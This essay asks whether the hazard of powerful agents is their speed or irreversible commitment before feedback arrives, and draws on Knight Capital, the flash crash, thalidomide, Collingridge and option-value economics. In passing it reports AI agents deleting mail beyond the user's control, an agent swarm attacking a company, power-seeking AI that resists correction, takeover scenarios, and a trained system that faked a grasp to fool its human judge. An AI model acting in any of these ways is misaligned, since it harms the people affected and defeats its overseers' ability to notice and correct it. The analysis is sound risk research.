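# Irreversible commitment before feedback, or speed itself, as the hazard in powerful agents

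## Fast action and slow consequences: the question and its terms

A company, a government or an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do great harm that nobody intended. Some people who study such accidents think the danger comes from the agent's speed. Others think it comes from how much the agent does irreversibly before anyone learns that something is wrong. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that acts fast will often have done a lot by the time a warning arrives.

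A faulty trading program can send out thousands of orders and lose more than the firm can afford within minutes. The losses show up in the firm's accounts almost as soon as the orders go through. A drug can damage unborn children, as thalidomide did around 1960, even though doctors prescribe it to one patient at a time, at the ordinary pace of medicine. The patients seem well, and the harm appears only when the children are born. By then, many more women have taken the drug. Stopping the trading program sooner would save the firm most of its money, but a faster response would not help the first families affected by the drug, because no one could see the harm for months.

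### The terms

The *rate of action* is the number of consequential actions that an agent or institution takes per unit of time. For an AI, this can differ greatly from computing speed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known comparison that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. This comparison counts computing steps, and a system that computes for a billion cycles and then sends one e-mail has taken only one action. A drug company that ships a million tablets in an afternoon has taken a great many actions, even though its managers think at ordinary human speed.

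*Latency* is the time from an action until anyone can observe its harm. It is seconds for the trading program and the rest of the pregnancy for the drug. A better instrument can shorten latency, but more alert people cannot.

*Response time* begins when latency ends, at the moment the harm becomes observable, and lasts until the action stops. It covers recognising the harm, deciding what to do and stopping the action, any of which can be slow. *Risk Amplifiers*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, recounts how OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training GPT-2, an early language model, so that training pushed the model towards the text it was meant to avoid. Anyone reading the output could have seen this during the run, but the researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial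 superintelligence) describes a mishap in which the delay came after recognition. A director at Meta saw an AI agent deleting messages from her mailbox, could not get it to stop, and had to run to her computer to halt it by hand.

Latency and response time together make up the *feedback delay*. For whole societies, the response time may well be the longer part. The historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to control it, and by the time they know enough, too many people have an interest in keeping it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have coped with this dilemma, points to an underlying imbalance, in which the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective.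 Latency accounts for much of the early ignorance, and the people who benefit from the technology then lengthen the response time.

An *irreversible commitment* is an action whose harmful effects nobody can undo with reasonable expense or effort once people know of the harm. Irreversibility is distinct from latency, although the two often occur together. If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's database, the loss is irreversible but has no latency, because everyone can see it at once. A billing error that overcharges every customer by a few cents may go unnoticed for years, but when an auditor finds it, the company can work out what it owes and refund the money.

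Many harms are only partly reversible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road first and started cleaning them up afterwards. Cleaning the air later does not bring back the people it killed in the meantime. The article counts such late correction as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change in nature comes first.

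The *committed share* is the fraction of all planned action that an agent has already irreversibly taken by the time a warning can stop the rest. Suppose a manufacturer plans to sell a million courses of a drug, and patients have taken 900,000 of them by the day it comes off the market. The committed share is nine tenths, and even a perfectly clear warning could spare only the last tenth of the patients. If sales had stopped after 10,000 courses, the share would have been one per cent. A higher rate of action and a longer feedback delay both tend to raise the share. It does not measure the size of the harm, since one per cent of a plan that covers a whole population may still be a disaster.

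The usual way to keep that share small is *staging*, in which the agent takes a small first part of the action and waits out the feedback delay before doing more. Drug trials work this way, and so do software releases that go to a few users first. The wait has to be as long as the delay, because a week's trial of a program will catch a crash on the first day but miss a harm that takes a year to appear.

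### Why the question arises for AI

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that a very capable AI system would cause a catastrophe by accident. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he considers stories in which an AI system pursues the goal people gave it with no regard for side effects, such as flooding a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls these stories self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains "yet so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. They also require people gifted enough to build such a machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Pinker argues that intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals, and that engineers could not forget to install this ability. An agent able to do catastrophic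 damage would therefore be too competent to do it by mistake.

This is a good argument against elementary blunders, but it is much weaker against mistakes that look like sound judgement on all the evidence available at the time. Hidden harms produce mistakes of that kind. *Risk Amplifiers* lists leaded petrol, asbestos and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer among the technologies that people released and only later found to be harmful. Competent chemists and engineers developed these products, but they could not use observations that nobody had yet made. Tobacco is also on the list but fits less well, because cigarette companies kept selling long after the harm was known, so the list supports the reply to Pinker only where the harm was unknown at the time.

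Pinker does have evidence that testing and correction work, since death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. But most such deaths follow soon after the accident, so the statistics that guided the improvements were available quickly. Another of his points helps the other side. He writes that knowledge of the world comes from testing explanations against reality, which happens at the pace of physical events, and that running an algorithm faster does not speed those events up. If so, a very fast AI system that had designed a new drug would still have to wait for the births, unless it could work out the harm from what people already knew.

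Carlsmith sets accidents aside for a different reason. In 2022 he estimated a more than ten per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. But he expects such a catastrophe to come from systems that seek power and resist correction. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown does not work against the people trying to contain it. Without power-seeking, Carlsmith sees far less reason to think that harm would grow into an existential catastrophe, since people could notice it and stop it first. This reasoning depends on people noticing the harm in time. If the latency is longer than the time a system needs to do irreversible damage on a large scale, people may fail to contain the harm even though nothing opposes them.

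None of this shows that capable AI systems will make such mistakes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) counts confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things that people cannot risk in a future superintelligent AI, but he is describing what is at stake, not estimating how likely such errors are. In the comments on the online essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, its author argues that theoretical knowledge mostly comes from trying things, so an AI doing something radically new would have nothing to draw on and might kill people "by accident anyway". One reader replies that mistakes would almost disappear above some level of intelligence, because the system could simulate the world before it acted. Much of the disagreement about accidents is over how much of a hidden harm an agent can work out in advance.

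Some experimental evidence on how AI systems fail bears on the question, but only indirectly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 the same questions and programming tasks many times, usually at least 30, and separated the errors that recurred in the same form from those that varied between attempts. The share of inconsistent errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The researchers expect capable systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and consider consistent pursuit of a wrong goal less likely. However, they measured the proportion of errors that were inconsistent, and larger models made fewer errors overall, so the results do not show that accidents become more common as models improve. The main tasks also had answer keys or automatic tests, so the experiments barely tested the effect of latency.

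When Hägele and colleagues averaged many attempts at the same question, the inconsistent part of the error shrank roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. They point out that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because nobody can usually reset the world and let the agent try again. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, for example, further attempts won't bring it back.

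Even if a capable agent can cause a catastrophe by accident, it is still an open question whether AI makes such accidents worse by acting faster. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that as AI systems get faster, the people involved will increasingly slow the process down, and that businesses will feel pressure to remove them. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* summarises a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch in which governance falls behind the speed and opacity of commerce between machines. Both accounts are about response time, and neither shows that a faster machine's harms stay hidden for longer. There are three main positions on what speed does.

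- **Speed is the hazard.** An agent that acts faster than people can recognise a problem and stop it will have done most of its damage before they intervene, even if the harm was visible from the first second. The remedy is to limit the pace, or to build brakes that work as fast as the agent does.
- **Commitment before feedback is the hazard.** What matters is how much an agent has irreversibly done by the time a warning can stop it, and a slow institution can do as much as a fast machine if the harm stays hidden for long enough. The remedy is staging, with waits as long as the feedback delay, however fast the agent works in between.
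- **Faster use reveals harm sooner and so can reduce it.** A system that many people use early will show its faults early, while there is still time to correct them, and holding it back may only postpone the discovery. The remedy is to put it to use quickly and watch it closely.

The deleted database does not help to choose between the first two positions, because the agent both acted faster than anyone could stop it and committed everything before any feedback arrived. The drug's harm is harder to explain by speed, since doctors prescribed it at an ordinary human pace. The drug case also fits the third position poorly. More prescriptions in the first month would have meant more births to learn from later, but would not have shortened any pregnancy.

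## The case that speed itself is the danger

Training and better alarms can shorten people's response time, but only a little. Someone who has to read a message, ring a colleague and find the right switch still needs minutes, and a parliament may need years. Machines have no comparable limit. If an agent takes one consequential action a minute and its overseers need ten minutes to stop it, ten more actions go through after the first sign of trouble. If it takes a thousand actions a second, the same ten-minute delay lets through 600,000.

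A faster agent also causes more failures in the same amount of time. Suppose one action in ten thousand fails, and each failure takes an engineer an hour to sort out. An agent that takes ten thousand actions a day creates an hour of work a day. If it runs a hundred times faster at the same failure rate, it creates a hundred hours of work a day. The engineer can't keep up, and has to choose which failures to look at before knowing which are serious.

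### Thinking fast and acting fast

In *Slow Motion Videos as AI Risk Intuition Pumps* (2022), the researcher Andrew Critch takes this reasoning to its extreme. For about twelve years he had been telling people that AI could end humanity, and they kept asking for a single story of how it would happen. When he gave them one, they thought of a way to prevent it and went back to believing there was no risk. So he began showing them a slow-motion video of a train pulling into a station, in which the waiting crowd hardly moves.

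Critch then asks his listeners to imagine AI systems around the world that decide and act ten million times faster than people do. One year for us would be ten million years for them, and humans would look to them like plants or rocks. Human civilisation shows little regard for plants and insects, and he thinks a digital civilisation could just as quickly become one with no humans left alive. The scenario does not depend on any one plan of attack, so showing that a particular plan could be blocked does not refute it.

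Critch tried the comparison on about thirty people, half of them with the video, and found that those who watched it spent much longer thinking up their own ideas of what could go wrong. This is some evidence that the video makes people think, but it isn't evidence that AI will act at such speeds. Several readers of his post doubted that it would. Some thought the figure of ten million, which compares transistors with brain cells, was far too high, though one of them found a hundredfold speed-up plausible and thought the argument mostly still held at that speed.

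Other readers objected that thinking faster does not mean acting faster. The energy needed to move an object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that flew a hundred times faster would need at least ten thousand times the energy. A plan that depends on persuading people also has to wait for them to answer.

An AI system may not need to move quickly, however, if it can do many things at once. One reader imagined it holding thousands of conversations simultaneously, and another imagined it working a thousand jobs under different names and paying people to do the physical work. This would raise the rate of action without making any single action faster. A third reader expected AI systems that work around slow humans to outcompete those that wait for them. Critch concedes that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe, and claims only that it matters a great deal in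 many scenarios. Speed should matter most where the actions are messages between computers and physical limits hardly apply, as has been true in financial markets for years.

### Knight Capital and the flash crash

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, nearly destroyed itself in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm. Knight's technicians had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out customers' orders but missed the eighth. An old function on that server kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded.

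When the market opened, 212 customer orders set off the old function. Knight's system then made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, averaging about 1,500 a second. The firm ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

The unwanted positions were visible almost as soon as trading began, but Knight's staff could not find the cause. They made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there too. They had also missed a chance to catch the problem before the market opened, when Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned an error. These e-mails were not meant as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

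The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many firms and, according to the joint report that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that September, began with one large fund's attempt to protect itself against falling share prices. At 2.32 in the afternoon, the fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly traded them with one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

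Prices collapsed across the stock market and then mostly recovered by three o'clock. Between 2:40 and three o'clock, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, so part of the harm was reversible.

Neither accident shows that trading had to be slower, though the two support the speed view about as well as any examples could. Latency was close to zero in both, and nearly all the damage happened during the response time. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, a working limit would have stopped the system within a second or two. During the flash crash, the futures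 exchange's automatic brake halted trading in the S&P 500 contracts for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Buyers came back, and the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the computers were trading as fast as ever.

Such caps and halts are limited because someone has to set them in advance, for a harm they have thought of. American exchanges had adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, but these never took effect in the crash of May 2010. At that hour of the afternoon, the Dow Jones index had to fall by 20 per cent to trigger them, and it fell by about 9. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, meant to give staff time to check what was going on. When many firms paused at once, buyers disappeared from individual stocks and prices fell further. Regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks only after the 2010 crash. A slower market would have given people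 more time to respond, even to problems nobody had planned for.

This is a fair point, but it applies less to Knight than to the crash. Knight only had to foresee that it could lose money, not that an old function would start running on one server, because the effect of almost any trading fault can be measured in money. An AI agent that handles e-mail, software and medical records can do many kinds of harm that have no common unit, and its owners will probably forget to set a limit on some of them. Making such an agent act more slowly offers some protection against harms that nobody has listed, provided that people can see them when they happen.

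### The pacing problem

Governments usually respond far more slowly than trading firms. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues call the resulting gap between technology and law the *pacing problem*. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Marchant gives two causes: legislators wrote many laws as if technology would stay much the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt.

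In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the same gap with Treebeard, a wise, tree-like creature from *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard needs a full day to say hello to another of his kind, so the hobbits can hardly rouse him in time to save his forest. Amodei notes that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

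However, lawmakers could close this kind of gap by acting sooner, just as developers could by going more slowly. In a later essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei proposes that companies agree on voluntary standards while legislation is pending, which would shorten the response time without slowing development.

In *Slowing the Pace of Technological Change?* (2016), the political scientist E. J. Woodhouse argues that innovation can outrun a society's ability to learn from experience and correct its mistakes, and that people should treat the pace as something they can choose. He favors going slowly because it leaves time to learn, which brings his argument close to Collingridge's dilemma. On that reasoning, slowing down helps only if relevant experience arrives in the time gained. If a product's harm takes twenty years to appear,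 introducing the product over ten years instead of five will not reveal the harm before the rollout is complete.

### The calls to pace AI development

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to make the case themselves. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). "The frontier" means the most capable models at any time. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the statement with comments from signatories.

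The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that development then accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They say society may therefore need more time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, though they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a podcast interview quoted in Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly said that pacing might be necessary to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities.

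Speed here means how fast companies develop new models, not how fast a model acts. A model that took ten years to build could still send a thousand orders a second. The signatories say fast development is dangerous because people do not finish studying one model before a more capable one replaces it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects new models every couple of weeks that significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend). He worries that work to reduce these risks will fall behind.

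If this is the mechanism, the pace of development matters only relative to the pace of the protective work. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support preparing for a slowdown, but they also think that with the right preparation AI could advance faster than it does today with the risks under control. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomes the admission that society might need time, but sees little use in security measures or oversight once AI systems start improving themselves. A signatory at Google DeepMind says that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Extra time would help if researchers used it to invent such a test, but not if they only ran the existing tests for longer.

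Amodei signed the statement, and in September he went further, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, when nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Trying to make AI safe by studying the models of that period felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, he argues, and spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his other uses for the time, including better testing and research into what happens inside the models.

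Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He believes this has drastically sped up progress since about summer 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Some outside evidence supports the claim. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, the evaluation organisation METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

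The other development came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He offers no calculation to support this. His worry is also mainly about capability, since such a swarm would be dangerous even if it took ten years to arrive. The pace of development matters because it determines how long people have to correct the misalignment before then.

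In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposes that Congress legislate "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Some critics think that no pace would be safe. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

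A company could train its models and run its agents as fast as it liked before and after the ninety-day wait, even though Amodei calls the rule a speed limit. The rule is a form of staging because it is meant to give people time to study a model before they build on it. Ninety days may be plenty of time to find a fault that shows up in ordinary testing, but the wait will be over before anyone can see a fault that shows up only in later models that the new one helps build.

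## The case that committing before feedback is the danger

Suppose two companies each plan to sell a million courses of a drug whose harm takes nine months to appear. The first sells 100,000 courses a month, so it has sold 900,000 by the time the first cases appear. The second sells 10,000 courses in a single day, then waits nine months, ready to sell the remaining 990,000 in a week if no harm appears. The second company sells faster than the first whenever it is selling, but it has sold only 1% of its courses when the harm appears.

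People who hold this position think speed matters only when it leads to irreversible commitments before feedback arrives. The argument is older than modern AI, and its best-known version is about cars and power stations.

### Choosing what is easy to correct

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge described a dilemma: people rarely understand a technology's harms while they can still easily change it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed how cars worked and how people used them, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the dependence on oil. People now know about both, but so much has developed around the car that changing it means changing many other things too.

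Collingridge doesn't expect better forecasting to solve this. Someone who introduces a new technology cannot list the possible results, let alone know the odds of each, as someone betting on a roulette wheel can. Collingridge calls this deciding under *ignorance*, and thinks calculations of expected gain are useless there. He looks instead for decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage in the meantime.

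This definition covers the whole feedback delay and the severity of the harm, but not how fast anyone acts, so a decision can meet it or fail it regardless of how quickly or carefully it was made.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out several pieces of practical advice that follow from this argument. If planners don't know what it would cost to fix a mistake, they should prefer options with low fixed costs, because they will lose less money if they have to abandon the project. They should keep several technologies available so they don't depend on any one. Many small units are better than a few large ones, even though small units are often more expensive to run. After the decision, someone should keep checking its real consequences for signs of error.

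Collingridge admits that all this costs money. Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate what it would cost to monitor the air for it. The unforeseen mistakes may also be rare or trivial. When people urgently need a result, as in the search for an AIDS cure, it may be reasonable to give up some flexibility to get it.

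Collingridge answers that people can judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system itself, without predicting what will happen to it. This is partly right. A planner can see that ten small power stations would be easier to abandon one by one than a single huge one, but can't tell from this whether the flexibility is worth an extra billion dollars. Croy settles for a weaker rule, that people who know little about a new technology should pursue several versions of it and make sure some are easy to correct.

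Croy also counts slow development as one way of making a technology easier to correct. It produces fewer mistakes in a given time and gives people longer to react to them. Slowness is therefore useful, but only as a way to commit less before feedback arrives, and other ways may have fewer drawbacks.

Croy applies the advice to computers in schools and universities. Developers in the 1990s could build *expert systems*, which took over decisions such as marking students' work, or programs that gave teachers better information and left the decisions to them. Croy expected the second kind to be easier to correct, because teachers can adapt to unforeseen situations and sometimes learn from a single case. He thought the strength of automated teaching was that it could reach an almost unlimited number of students. A flaw in the marking would also reach all of them, so a school system that switched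 every class at once would commit far more students to the program than one that started with a few classes.

### Slow projects that were hard to correct

Collingridge's later work suggests that slow projects are often hard to correct, which would be surprising if speed were the main danger. He studied prefabricated high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. According to Genus and Stirling, he looked for four warning signs: a long lead time between the decision and a working product, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. These features may make a technology cheaper once it is running, but they make mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

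A long lead time delays feedback. Suppose a country orders one nuclear power station a year, all of the same design, and each takes ten years to build. Although one order a year is slow, the country will have committed itself to ten stations before the first one opens and shows how well the design runs.

In a 1983 study of nuclear power in Britain, the United States and France, Collingridge concluded that technologies this inflexible did not deserve to be developed. He wanted governments to stop work on the breeder reactor, which makes new fuel as it runs, because he thought it would be even harder to correct than ordinary reactors.

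Feedback can also arrive on time and mislead people. Collingridge describes a *hedging circle* in which energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so demand does grow, and the planners conclude that they were right to build. Nobody learns that a smaller system or better insulation would have done as well.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives some reason to doubt Collingridge's choice of nuclear power as the leading example. The article puts the expected number of public deaths from radiation at zero for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and close to zero for Fukushima in 2011. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and its radiation may cause about 4,000 more early deaths. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans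 in 2010 alone. The article attributes the low death tolls from nuclear power to backup safety systems, competent operators and the small number of plants, which made supervision easier. Most operators had never seen a severe accident, but they knew what they feared and built in protection against it.

So people can sometimes keep a technology safe even though they could not easily abandon it. But a safe power station can still be a very expensive mistake, and cost was a large part of Collingridge's complaint. The precautions also depended on knowing roughly what could go wrong. According to the article, governments have coped best with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. Chemists can work out much of what a new engine will emit before anyone builds it, because they understand combustion. Governments had much more trouble when scientists first had to discover how the harm came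 about, as with the smog that car exhaust forms in sunlight. Collingridge's advice is most useful for harms like this, which no one knows to guard against.

Genus and Stirling think researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect most of his remedies, treating him as if he recommended little more than finding and fixing errors. They also find gaps in his account. He wants the people a technology affects to have a say in it, but doesn't explain how to identify them beforehand or give them real influence. His preference for small steps also fits badly with problems such as climate change, which call for large changes soon. Genus and Stirling point out that small steps can add up to a radical change, but concede that this doesn't fully resolve the conflict. If harm is already building up, waiting for more information can be an irreversible commitment too.

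### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, argued that people have an extra reason to put off an action they cannot undo if they may learn more later. This is called the *irreversibility effect*.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now. The dam would earn 4 in the first period. In the second period it would bring either a gain of 10 or, if it ruined the fishery downstream, a loss of 14. The two outcomes are equally likely, and nobody could remove the dam once it was there. If the government builds now, it can expect

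4 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−14) = 2.

This is more than zero, so a simple cost-benefit calculation favours building. But suppose that biologists will finish studying the fishery before the second period begins. If the government waits, it loses the 4 but can build only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The government should wait, even though the dam looked worthwhile. But if the biologists report only after its second decision, the government should build at once, which is worth 2. Building in the second period without their report would bring an expected loss of 2, so a government that waited would not build at all and would get 0. Waiting takes as long and costs as much in both cases, but it is worth 5 only if the report arrives before the second decision.

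Irreversibility matters just as much. If the government could remove the dam at no cost as soon as it heard bad news, building now would be worth 4 + ½ × 10 = 9, so the government should start straight away. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists three requirements for the effect: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more.

Economists use two measures of what waiting adds. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they differ. The *quasi-option value* is what the news is worth to someone who has kept the valley as it is. In the example it is 5, because waiting is worth 5 with the news and 0 without it. The measure investors use, named after the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, also accounts for what they give up by waiting. In the example it is 3, because waiting is worth 5 and building now is worth 2.

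### When the prospect of news doesn't favour waiting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone built anything. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this *independent learning*. A government can learn this way by studying fish before it builds a dam, but people often learn about a harm only by causing some of it. If building the dam were the only way to discover its effect on the fishery, the government would learn nothing about that effect by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled AI adoption with this second kind of learning in mind.

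A small trial may avoid the problem. Suppose a trial dam on a side stream costs 1 and shows, before the second period, how the full dam would affect the fishery. Trying it first is worth 5 − 1 = 4, which is still better than building the full dam now. This is staging, and in this example it is worthwhile as long as the trial costs less than 3. But if the fish take twenty years to decline and the trial lasts two, the government will have paid for the trial and still not know how the full dam would affect the fishery.

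The irreversibility effect can also reverse. The dam is an all-or-nothing choice, and Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the conclusions need changing when people can choose how much to develop. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out a condition under which the prospect of better information later justifies a smaller commitment now. Under the opposite condition, it justifies a larger one.

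To see how this can happen, suppose a factory can release up to two tonnes of waste a year into a lake for two years. Each year the first tonne earns it 10 and the second earns 6. The lake can absorb either two tonnes in total or four, with equal odds, and going over the limit would cost 100. If the owners will never learn the limit, they should release one tonne a year, which earns 20 and is certainly safe. Now suppose scientists will measure the limit after the first year. The owners can then expect to earn 23 in total if they release one tonne in the first year, and 24 if they release two. Because they will learn the limit in time to stop, they do better to release twice as much waste in the first year.

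In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied a similar choice about pollution that accumulates. They found that the prospect of better science can justify either more or less pollution today, depending on people's attitudes to risk. For a standard family of preferences, that prospect justifies polluting less only if people's *prudence* (roughly, how strongly uncertainty makes them save) is more than twice their aversion to risk.

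Prevention can be irreversible too. A power company cannot get back the money it spends on filters, so it has a reason to delay buying them if it might later learn that the smoke is harmless. But it might also learn that the smoke does lasting damage, which is a reason to emit less now. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the two possible losses.

These exceptions count against a general rule of going slowly, but they count less against the view that the danger is commitment before feedback. The factory can safely release more in the first year only because the measurement will arrive before the second. If the scientists took two years, the owners would be back to one tonne a year. Still, the exceptions show that a large first step can sometimes be right, even if it is irreversible.

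### Trial and error with hidden harms

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), makes a similar argument about AI in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if this method works for AI, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on situations where it fails. People often discuss one such situation, *fast takeoff*, in which a sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave engineers no second attempt. But he thinks trial and error can also fail without such a jump.

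One of Wentworth's examples is leaded petrol. As he tells it, the petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the harm appeared so slowly that a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, and public use ended up serving as that test. He considers the objection that people would notice anything capable of wiping them out, and replies that they might notice the final cause but miss an earlier one. For instance, a technology might slowly make people more stupid or aggressive until they could no longer deal with some other danger. He doesn't claim this is likely.

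Harm can also stay hidden because nobody asks about it. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in their garages. The generator works as promised, and he publishes the plans on the internet, where he can't take them back. He never thought to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb, and anyone can. Testing the generator as a source of power, however long, would not have revealed this.

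Some efforts to fix problems make the remaining ones harder to see. Wentworth describes a software executive who rewards developers when fewer error messages reach the manager's screen. The developers stop reporting errors, the software fails silently, and the customers are no better off. He fears the same from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train an AI system towards behaviour that people rate highly. In one experiment, a system learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to the human judge to have grasped it. Training of this kind corrects the mistakes that people notice and may favour those they overlook, so the remaining faults can stay hidden for longer while the developers see steady improvement.

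A reader objects in the comments that trial and error can partly succeed. Methods such as RLHF fix some problems even though they hide others, so they may bring developers closer to a safe system. Whether that is close enough depends on how hard the problem is. Wentworth answers that companies will do a lot of trial and error anyway, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs. More research of the same kind would make a difference only if the ordinary amount fell just short, which he thinks is rare. He is also almost certain that trial and error will fail to align an AI with general abilities like a person's.

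The reader points out that Wentworth rests much of this confidence on an argument by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who is far less pessimistic himself. Neither of them offers data on how near a miss would be. But for harms that are slow to appear, the reader's idea of degrees seems better. If a harm takes twenty years to show, engineers who wait for the results get only one attempt in that time. An instrument that revealed the same harm after five years would give them four, which might not be enough but would be an improvement.

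Another reader of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* suggests that the real problem is "irreversible catastrophe" rather than fast takeoff. Given enough attempts, trial and error should eventually find a solution if there is one, but the catastrophe may come first. An extremely fast takeoff allows no attempts, while a slower one allows some but perhaps too few. The problem may also keep changing as AI systems become more capable. Wentworth agrees and explains that he named fast takeoff because people usually describe the danger that way.

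The pace of development still matters on this account because it helps determine how many attempts engineers get. But slowing down helps only with faults that show up in the time gained.

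## The case that acting faster reveals harm sooner

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans argues that if regulators can learn about harm only from real use, they should generally want more use early on, because wider use makes them more likely to discover a harm while they can still act on it. For example, a school system that bans AI tutors for two years will learn nothing from its own pupils about whether the tutors make them lazy.

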